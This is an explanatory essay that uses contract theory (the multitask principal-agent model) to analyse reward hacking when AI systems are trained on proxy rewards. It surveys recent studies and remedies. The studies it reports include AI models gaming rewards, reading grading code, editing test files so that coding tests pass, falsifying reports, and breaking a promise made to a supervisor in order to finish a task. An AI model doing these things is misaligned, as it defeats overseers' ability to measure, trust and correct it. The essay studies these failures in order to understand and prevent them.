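Like the Department of Labor, AI developers often cannot reward exactly what they want. They may want answers that are accurate, clear and honest about uncertainty, but training needs a score a computer can calculate many thousands of times. They therefore use a proxy, a measurable objective in place of the one they want.

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In a game, the reward can be the points. For a language model, it is often the score from a reward model, a second system that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward models are imperfect partly because those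 choices are noisy. Developers usually also penalise the system for moving far from the base model, the system as it was before this stage of training.

The terms of the multitask model have counterparts in this process:

| Multitask model | AI training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Designer | A company building a research assistant |
| Agent | System in training | A language model |
| Tasks | Qualities of the output | Accuracy, clarity, honesty about doubt |
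| Effort | Limited computation or output length | Words spent on checking a source |
| Performance measure | Reward | The reward model's score |
| Incentive strength | How hard training pushes towards the reward | A weak or strong penalty for leaving the base model |
| Work done without a bonus | What the base model already does | Careful wording learned from human text |

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses much of this mapping. In the paper, a designer rewards several copies of a model, and each copy divides a limited amount of computation among the characteristics of its output, such as the topics in a list of references. The designer can reward only broad features of the list.

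Effort here means a scarce resource, so the system doesn't have to find the work unpleasant. For example, if an answer is limited to 300 words, a sentence that raises the score may replace one that explains a doubt.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A contract is incomplete if it does not settle what the parties should do in every circumstance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers cannot foresee everything, and trying to may not be worth the effort. They also lack techniques for turning some aims into a reward, much as courts cannot verify some actions. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they plan to revise the reward later.

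One example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the 1991 model directly. Fetching coffee involves two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as one. The designer of a self-driving car can reward arriving fast without speeding or crashing, but has no good way to reward letting other drivers merge. The designer may therefore do better to reward fast arrival less than is possible, or not at all. They offer this as a qualitative lesson and give no formula for how much to reduce the reward.

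They also compare the franchise that solves the one-task problem, in which the agent buys the firm, to giving a robot people's true values as its reward. The designer doesn't know how to write those values down, but can partly make up for this by adding broad results to a narrow reward. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network might also gain or lose reward with the network's revenue and publicity. Like the salesperson's revenue, these broad measures leave out less but are noisier.

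Law, custom and reputation add terms that a human worker's contract leaves out, so someone paid only for each box they carry across a room will still walk around a vase. A robot with the same reward has no such reason to avoid the vase.

### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and a robot increases a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, though no attribute can fall below its minimum.

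Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could improve its score by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The home contractor's care fell to zero for the same reason.

An attribute at its floor is not necessarily a disaster. The second theorem gives conditions under which any incomplete proxy eventually brings people's welfare down to any level one cares to name, however low:

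- **No endless good direction.** Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded).
- **A low enough floor.** At least one omitted attribute can become bad enough.

If the first condition fails, not every proxy is certain to cause harm. Roughly, the condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns, so that each additional unit adds less value for the resources it uses.

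Their example is a system that recommends content and affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, giving a total value of 16, and no score can fall below zero. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, total value rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

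The loss is modest here because the floor is zero. The theorem is more worrying for qualities that can become very bad, such as the accuracy of medical advice, where one wrong answer can do much more harm than an unclear one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes as they are, any gain on the proxy is a real gain, although they admit this is hard when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy so that it rewards whatever is most valuable at the margin. In the example, people would reward revenue and engagement at first and stop the system when all four scores reach 5.

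Revising the measures works only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it may waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. The Department of Labor also revised its measures repeatedly, but years apart.

### Wang and Huang's distortion result

In the 2021 model, the robot cares about nothing except the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow a system to have absorbed some of the designer's values as well. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward while failing the aim it stood for. They present it as an instance of Holmström and Milgrom's result and start from five axioms:

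1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The system's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Total effort is limited.
5. Each tool the system can use adds at least one quality that matters, and some pairs of tools add another.

The fifth matters only for their claim about tools. Suppose that a quality is worth v to the designer and has a reward weight of p, and that the reward drives a share s of the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if it gave each quality this weight:

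measured: s·p + (1 − s)·v

unmeasured: (1 − s)·v

More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

The proof uses the ratio of each quality's weight to its true value, which is 1 − s for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. Suppose an unmeasured quality received at least as much effort as in the designer's ideal plan. Every measured quality would then receive more effort than in that plan, because its weight relative to the unmeasured quality is higher than in the plan. Total effort would exceed the limit, which is impossible. Every unmeasured quality therefore gets less effort than in the ideal plan, unless the ideal plan also gives it none.

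#### Two qualities, one rewarded

Suppose that two qualities are equally valuable, effort e on either produces √e of it, and the system has one unit of effort to divide. An equal split is ideal. The reward puts a weight of 1 on the first quality and 0 on the second, so the system's weights are 1 and 1 − s. The system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights.

| Share of behaviour driven by the reward | Effort on the rewarded quality | Effort on the other | Value lost |
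|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 75% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 29% |

Small distortions cost very little because, near an equal split, effort is worth about the same on either quality. The loss grows quickly once the neglected quality is scarce. (The share of value that remains is the cosine of the angle between the designer's values and the system's weights.)

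#### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio of weight to value the distortion index, and use it to explain two familiar faults of language models. If the people who compare answers cannot easily tell when a pleasing answer is wrong and an unwelcome one is true, the reward model will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the trained system will flatter users. The system will also pad its answers if longer ones score better, even though the designer wants short ones.

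A designer can often calculate the reward weights before release by checking how the reward model's score changes with each quality. Most employers cannot examine their performance measures this way. But the designer still has to list the qualities, assign a value to each, and estimate s by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

A measured quality can get too little effort even when its index is above 1, although Wang and Huang state that any such quality gets too much. Suppose three equally valuable qualities have reward weights of 5, 2 and 0, and the reward drives half of behaviour. Their indices are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and with the same √e the system gives them 78, 20 and 2 percent of its effort. The second quality gets much less than its ideal third because the first draws effort away from it. A designer should therefore compare the indices with one another rather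 than with 1.

### How much the proof assumes

Wang and Huang chose axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny. However, the formula for the system's weights is an additional assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Once total effort is fixed and unmeasured qualities carry less weight relative to their value, the conclusion follows almost immediately. As a partial check, they suggest varying the system's budget and seeing whether its choices are consistent with any fixed set of weights.

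If total effort is fixed, the reward can only do harm, because the system would divide its effort ideally if s were zero. The model therefore gives no reason to train on a reward. Real training also makes systems more capable, just as a bonus makes a teacher work harder. In the two-quality example, total effort would have to rise by 11 percent to make up for the loss when the reward drives half of behaviour, and by 67 percent when it drives 90 percent.

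Assuming fixed effort also rules out complementary skills, like those that made the teacher's bonus so useful. For example, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems might make a system better at finding errors in arguments, even if it is never rewarded for finding them.

Wang and Huang reply that such spillovers reduce the distortion without removing it, which is right within their model. If half of the output on the rewarded quality also counts towards the other one, the loss at s = 0.5 falls from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. But this loss is measured against an ideal plan. A designer deciding whether to train on a reward needs to know whether the unmeasured quality will become worse than it is now, and the proof does not show that it will.

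The proof also treats the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, but they have only a partial argument for this.

### Whether measurement falls behind as tools multiply

Giving an AI system tools, such as web search, code execution and messaging, adds ways for it to go wrong. Wang and Huang count at least one quality for each tool, whether the system uses it correctly, and one more for each pair of tools that interact, whether the output of one is suitable for the other. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. Designers who can evaluate five qualities per tool would cover 91 percent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share covered falls towards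 zero as tools are added.

The counting is correct if the axiom about pairs is correct. Wang and Huang also conclude from their first result that reward hacking gets worse without limit. But that result shows only that some distortion exists, not that it grows as coverage falls. In their model, whether it grows depends on what happens to the reward weights. The next table assumes many equally valuable qualities and a reward that drives half of behaviour.

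| Share of qualities measured | Value lost if each measured quality keeps a reward weight of 1 | Value lost if the total reward weight stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column, the reward covers so little that it hardly shifts any effort, and the system mostly follows the values it has absorbed. In the last column, the entire reward is concentrated on fewer and fewer qualities. That seems closer to a system whose training strongly rewards finishing the job, so the claim is plausible for such systems, but Wang and Huang have not proved it in general.

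They also deny that one score for the whole task could solve the problem, arguing that a single number gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But a single congruent score, one that rose with every quality in proportion to its value, would be enough to produce the ideal division of effort. Running a finished program, for example, reveals many faults in how the tools fitted together, but it will miss a security hole that does not affect the test. How well the score tracks value therefore matters more than the number of scores.

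### More than a warning about metrics

Discussions of reward hacking often cite Goodhart's law, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The saying applies to almost any failed metric but doesn't indicate which qualities will suffer.

Under the multitask model, unrewarded qualities should suffer most if they compete with rewarded ones for words or computation, and may improve if the rewarded work helps them. The loss should be slight while the reward has little influence, then grow quickly as that influence increases. If developers find a better way to measure a neglected quality, they should be able to reward the other qualities more strongly too, just as the school could pay more for basic skills once it had accurate essay marks.

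These predictions could be wrong. To test them, Wang and Huang propose giving the same base model different numbers of tools and measuring qualities that don't affect its reward. A more direct test would be to raise the reward weight on one quality, keep everything else the same, and check whether the unrewarded qualities that compete with it fall more than those that don't.

### Limiting optimisation as a muted incentive

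A school that cannot measure thinking skills can reduce the bonus on basic skills. AI developers can similarly limit how hard they optimise a proxy. The usual method is the penalty for leaving the base model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the trained system gives every answer the same probability as the base model and grows as the probabilities move apart. Training then maximises

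average reward − β × KL divergence

At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(reward/β), so a smaller β means a stronger incentive.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this formula to show how errors in a reward model do more damage as β falls. If the reward model scores an answer one point too high, the error alone makes that answer 2.7 times as likely, relative to correctly scored ones, when β is 1, and 55 times as likely when β is 0.25.

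The two-quality example shows why a designer might stop partway. Now suppose that training makes the system more capable, so that total effort is 1 + s instead of 1.

| Share of behaviour driven by the reward | Rewarded quality | Unrewarded quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.64 |
| 75% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| 100% | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

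Total value peaks when the reward drives about 55 percent of behaviour. By the last row, the rewarded quality has doubled, but total value is back where it started. A designer who looks only at the reward will see steady progress throughout.

#### What the theory proves

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under this law, however little information about the designer's preferences a proxy may contain, there is some proxy that, when optimised to a limited degree, beats the best policy chosen with no information. They also give conditions under which fully optimising a proxy would be catastrophic unless it contained an impractically large amount of information. The law offers limited reassurance because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer's actual proxy may not be one.

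Developers can also limit optimisation at the point when the system answers. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that true quality changes direction at most once as n rises. If it rises and then falls, they call the value of n at the peak the hacking threshold. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) covers a softer rule that only makes high-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. When the reward model is imperfect and n is fixed, there is also a best level for how strongly this rule favours those answers.

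Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, but it needs a further condition. Suppose that an answer is good if its proxy score is between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and useless otherwise. With best-of-n, the chance of keeping a good answer is 30 percent with one sample, 39 percent with two, 3 percent with 20 and 99 percent with 5,000, so expected quality rises, falls and then rises again. The result does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, a developer who stops at the first peak may miss a higher one.

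How far to optimise should also depend on how much the designer has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons between answers and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain over the base model is at most

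σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The divergence a designer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 0.1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about half. In their experiments, the best gains grew with the data in roughly this way.

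Beyond the point set by the data, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, but the bound does not imply that it does harm. Optimising a proxy that was the best possible estimate from the data would do no harm on average. The harm comes from proxies that overrate some answers, and its severity depends on the largest errors. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), hard optimisation remains useful if extreme true quality is more common than extreme error, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this analysis to cases where the error depends on the goal, and give an example of over-optimisation when large errors are common and extreme values of the goal are rare.

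#### Choosing the limit

The form of the penalty matters too. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that a penalty based on the χ² divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. The χ² penalty rises much faster than the KL penalty when training makes an answer far more likely than it was under the base model.

Developers can also average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between the result and the ideal then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Their proof requires the errors to cancel out on average, so it doesn't apply if all the reward models overlook the same quality.

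A weak incentive is a good choice only if the base model already behaves well. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it does not. A user values politically neutral answers at 2 and left-leaning ones at 1, but the base model gives left-leaning answers 90 percent of the time. Training on the user's true values with β = 1 lowers this share only to 77 percent. If the designer exaggerates the difference, rewarding neutral answers with 3 and left-leaning ones with 0, the share falls to 31 percent and the average value to the user rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

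They recommend exaggerating differences in this way while capping all rewards, which limits how far the system can move from the base model. A designer choosing β or the cap therefore needs to examine the base model first, including the qualities the reward leaves out, just as an employer should find out what people do on a fixed wage before offering a bonus.

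## Where the comparison with AI training holds and fails

Experiments published in 2026 support the multitask model's main prediction, that rewarding some skills can weaken others. They also show that a reward in training works differently from a bonus in a contract, which affects how many of an employer's remedies an AI developer can use.

### Skills outside the reward

In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) followed a language model that works in English and eight Indic languages, including Hindi and Tamil. After training it on examples, they used reinforcement learning to reward mathematics, correctly structured output, office tasks with software tools, and multiple-choice questions. None of these rewards depended on the language of the answer.

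| Test | Similar to a rewarded task? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 48.7 | 84.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions in Indic languages | Yes | 47.1 | 68.9 |
| Finding an answer in an English passage | No | 67.2 | 78.9 |
| Finding an answer in an Indic passage | No | 36.5 | 17.2 |

The last two rows use the same scoring rule, the overlap between the model's words and the correct ones. In terms of the teacher example, the rewarded skills look like complements to reading in English and substitutes for reading in Indic languages. Raj and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that skills help one another broadly in English because most of the rewarded work was in English, whereas Indic skills improve mainly when they resemble a rewarded task.

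The model may also simply have switched to English. The share of English answers to questions about Indic passages rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent. When the model answered the same question in both scripts during training, the answers in the Latin alphabet earned higher rewards on average, though they may also have been better in other ways. Switching languages need not use up a scarce resource, so this would be a case of a distorted reward rather than tasks competing for effort. Rescoring the answers by meaning, whatever their language, would help measure how much reading ability the model had lost.

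Part of the gain in mathematics also came from better formatting. The model was supposed to put its final answer in a box, which it did for 55 percent of its answers before training and 92 percent afterwards. Accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1 to 92.6 percent. Nobody regraded the unboxed answers by hand, so the model's mathematics may have improved much less than its score. These results come from a single training run.

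### A second reward that takes over

Developers often add a second reward for a quality such as brevity. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives their results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four tries | Average length in tokens |
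|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |

When trained with both rewards, the model learned to write a bare guess. This fits the equal compensation principle, because a point for brevity takes much less effort than a point for correctness. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the training method, that if one of two equally weighted rewards is easier to earn, the system ends up pursuing only that one, even if it starts out favouring the other.

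The last row is harder to predict from contract theory, because such a large cut in the rate on brevity should have weakened the incentive. The training method takes the difference between each answer's reward and the average reward for answers to the same question, then divides it by the spread of those rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and only one is short. The short answer earns w, the weight on brevity, and the others earn nothing, so it scores 2.6 standard deviations above the average whether w is 1 or 0.1. Lowering the weight therefore has no effect on the hardest questions, where no answer is correct.

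Li and colleagues also tried rewarding negative final answers, which are correct on only about 5 percent of the problems. At every reward weight from 0.1 to 0.5, a smaller model eventually gave almost only negative answers, though lower weights delayed this. With the larger model, a weight of 0.1 was safe. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

### When the grader becomes the aim

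Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether training makes a model care about the grader itself. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents, teaching one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and teaching the other the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

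| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports. It also appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In those coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preference grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed little. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one run of one family of models, and that training on the documents could have had side effects.

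In their theory, Wang and Huang treat the share of behaviour driven by the reward as a fixed number, but in o3 something like that share seems to have grown during training. Longer training may therefore make a system respond more strongly to whatever it takes the reward to be, as well as giving it more practice at the rewarded tasks.

### A reward is not a wage

A contract changes what the agent is paid for but leaves the agent's preferences as they are. If the factory drops its piece rate, the worker has no further reason to rush. Training changes what the system tends to do, and those tendencies remain after the rewards stop.

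Offering a trained model a reward in words is closer to a contract, but it seems to achieve little. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, identified which outcomes each of seven models preferred, such as saving lives in one country rather than another. They then gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to try hard, judges chose the resulting entry 76.8 percent of the time.

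Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. The offers had no detectable effect. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that promising five older models $1,000 raised their self-reported motivation and made them choose the paid task more often, but did not reliably improve their work. Calling a task pointless made the work worse.

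None of these models had a use for the money, and the sponsor's funds went to other people. The studies are therefore not evidence against rewards in training, which clearly change behaviour. They suggest that a user who wants better work should ask for it instead of offering to pay.

#### Why noise still matters

A system in training has no income to protect, so risk aversion has no counterpart, but noise in the grades makes it harder to detect which answers are better. Suppose two kinds of answer differ in quality by 0.2 and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 1. It takes about 200 gradings of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises this to about 800.

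More gradings help only if the errors are independent. If the grader overrates the worse kind of answer by 0.3 every time, training will favour that kind however many answers are graded. Enough noise made a distorted measure the better choice for the sales firm, but for a developer this happens only when gradings are expensive.

#### Inspecting and restoring the agent

A developer can also study a system in ways that no employer can study a worker, such as by comparing two copies with opposite beliefs. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of attention to graders in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, including some in which the model wrote nothing about graders.

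Inspection is less useful if training on its results teaches the system only what its overseers reward. Højmark and colleagues expect this to become a problem with capable models, but their experiments don't test that expectation.

### Which remedies carry over

#### Weaker optimisation

Besides penalising a system for moving away from the base model, a developer can stop training early. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, provide good evidence that this can help. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap AI grader to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on new questions and had a stronger grader, which cost 20 times as much, mark the same answers. In medicine, the stronger grader's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to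 600, while the cheap grader's score kept rising. In science, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46.

A developer needs the better grader to find the peak, but using it is practical because it only has to mark occasional samples. The likely failure is that a quality neither grader measures will have peaked earlier and already started to decline.

A penalty can also hold back useful learning. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that the usual KL penalty has this drawback, though it significantly reduces reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a different restraint, but its theory covers only certain kinds of hacking, so it recommends that developers monitor the others separately.

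#### More measures

To address neglected skills, Raj and colleagues trained a second version of their model with added rewards for following instructions in Indic languages and for using the right script. Its share of exactly correct answers on the Indic passages was 32.0 percent, up from 12.9 percent for the first version. But it scored 13.1 points lower than the first version on a coding test and 13.9 points lower on a general knowledge test. It also used the right script less often on one test, despite the reward for doing so. The researchers had changed several other parts of the training too, so they can't say which change caused which result.

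They then trained this second version further with an AI judge that scored whole answers. Within 20 steps, the model's overlap score on Indic passages fell from 50.4 to 17.7. Those skills were visible in the answers the judge scored, but it may have rated long explanations above short quotations. That would be a case of a measure covering a quality but giving it too little weight.

When one reward is much easier to earn than another, Li and colleagues recommend giving the easier one only if the answer is also correct. Sinclair-Desgagné's inspection scheme is similar, since the contractor can earn the second bonus only after earning the first. When Li and colleagues applied their rule, the larger model solved 58.1 percent of the problems in an average of 175 tokens. Its answers were 44 percent shorter than when only correctness was rewarded, and only slightly less often correct. The rule requires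 one main aim that can be measured reliably, because a system that can pass the correctness check with a wrong answer will collect both rewards.

#### Separate systems for separate tasks

When the school gave each teacher one subject, it could pay a strong bonus for basic skills without harming thinking skills. AI developers now often train specialist models separately, but then combine them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, each trained for one skill. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

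To combine the specialists, the developer has a single "student" model write answers. For each next token, the specialist for that kind of request supplies its own probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. In the Solar project this is the student's only training objective at that stage, so no reward for one skill can draw it away from another.

Raj and colleagues used the same technique to repair their model, with the version from before the AI judge was introduced as the teacher. This raised the overlap score from 17.7 to 47.1, close to the earlier 50.4. The comparison fails here because an employer has no earlier version of a worker to use in this way.

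Combining specialist models into one brings back some of the competition between tasks that training them separately was meant to avoid. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026), a combined model was better at mathematics and following instructions than the merged model it started from, but worse at code. *Open-MOPD* (2026) is largely about fixing such imbalances. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) finds that a specialist's guidance is harder to use when the specialist and the student favour different next tokens.

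Training separate specialists also adds no new measures, and some qualities, such as honesty, are needed in every answer. If coding requests go only to a coding specialist, the student's honesty about failed tests will depend largely on what that specialist learned, however good the safety specialist is.

#### Graders the system cannot predict

Yang and colleagues also tested random grading. At each training step, they dropped some of the criteria at random and rewarded the model only for the rest.

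| Largest model | Best score, all criteria | Best score, about half dropped | Late average, all criteria | Late average, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Randomly dropping grading criteria slowed the decline but hardly changed the best score. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given better answers than training to the end with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60 percent of the criteria made the average score late in training slightly worse than dropping none.

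The theory of opaque schemes can't explain the benefit, because it relies on an agent who wants insurance against an unlucky draw. The model in training has no such motive, and the luck would average out anyway because there is a new draw at every step. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that random grading adds the most noise to the reward for tricks that satisfy a single criterion, so the model learns those tricks more slowly. They call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

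Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has an independent, even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in only one step out of eight. Dropping them as a group removes all three in half the steps, and this worked better in the experiments. Random grading also failed badly when Li and colleagues tried it with three rewards, two of which were much easier to earn than correctness.

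A more capable system may find out what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues report that, in some tests, versions of o3 looked for or read the grading code in up to a third of attempts. A developer who relies on secrecy therefore has to prevent the system from accessing the grader.

### Whether this is the closest formal analogue

Wang and Huang's description of AI training as a "precise instance" of the multitask problem is too strong, because training has no counterpart to the wage or to the agent's dislike of risk, and it changes the agent's dispositions. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the multitask model is the closest formal account of which qualities suffer when a reward leaves some out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces reward hacking to developers compressing many values into a simpler score. Rival accounts are compatible with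 this explanation too, so they have to be compared on what each adds to it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account of incomplete contracts explains why rewards have gaps. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Raj and colleagues studied reliably answered in the language requested. Nothing in the reward encouraged it to keep doing so, and during training it largely stopped on the Indic passages. But the account gives no way to calculate how strong a reward should be, and Wang and colleagues describe it as mostly a conceptual framework. The multitask model provides a way to calculate this once someone has listed the qualities the reward leaves out, so the two accounts work well together.

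A statistical account of errors at extreme scores is that hard optimisation selects the answers the grader overrates most. It explains how far to optimise better than the multitask model does, especially when a developer simply picks the best-scoring of many answers. Li and colleagues cite a result that a KL penalty alone fails when very large errors are common enough.

It doesn't predict which qualities will decline, and on this point the experiments of Yang and colleagues favour the multitask model. Scores fell first on the criteria that needed specific content. Late in the science run with all criteria, every answer reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The limit made words scarce, and the model used them for what the cheap grader rewarded.

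The multitask model fits AI training worst when the system can tamper with the measure. Two of the AI models that Højmark and colleagues examined had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In Holmström and Milgrom's version with faking, each extra point gained by faking takes the agent more effort than the last, so a low bonus keeps faking small. Editing a test file takes about the same effort however many points it gains, so the system will either leave the file alone or take every point available, whatever the size of the reward.

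Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will undermine their own evaluation. If they are right, a further gain in capability could leave the designer worse off. Even if they are wrong, a developer should prevent the system from editing test files before adjusting the size of the reward.
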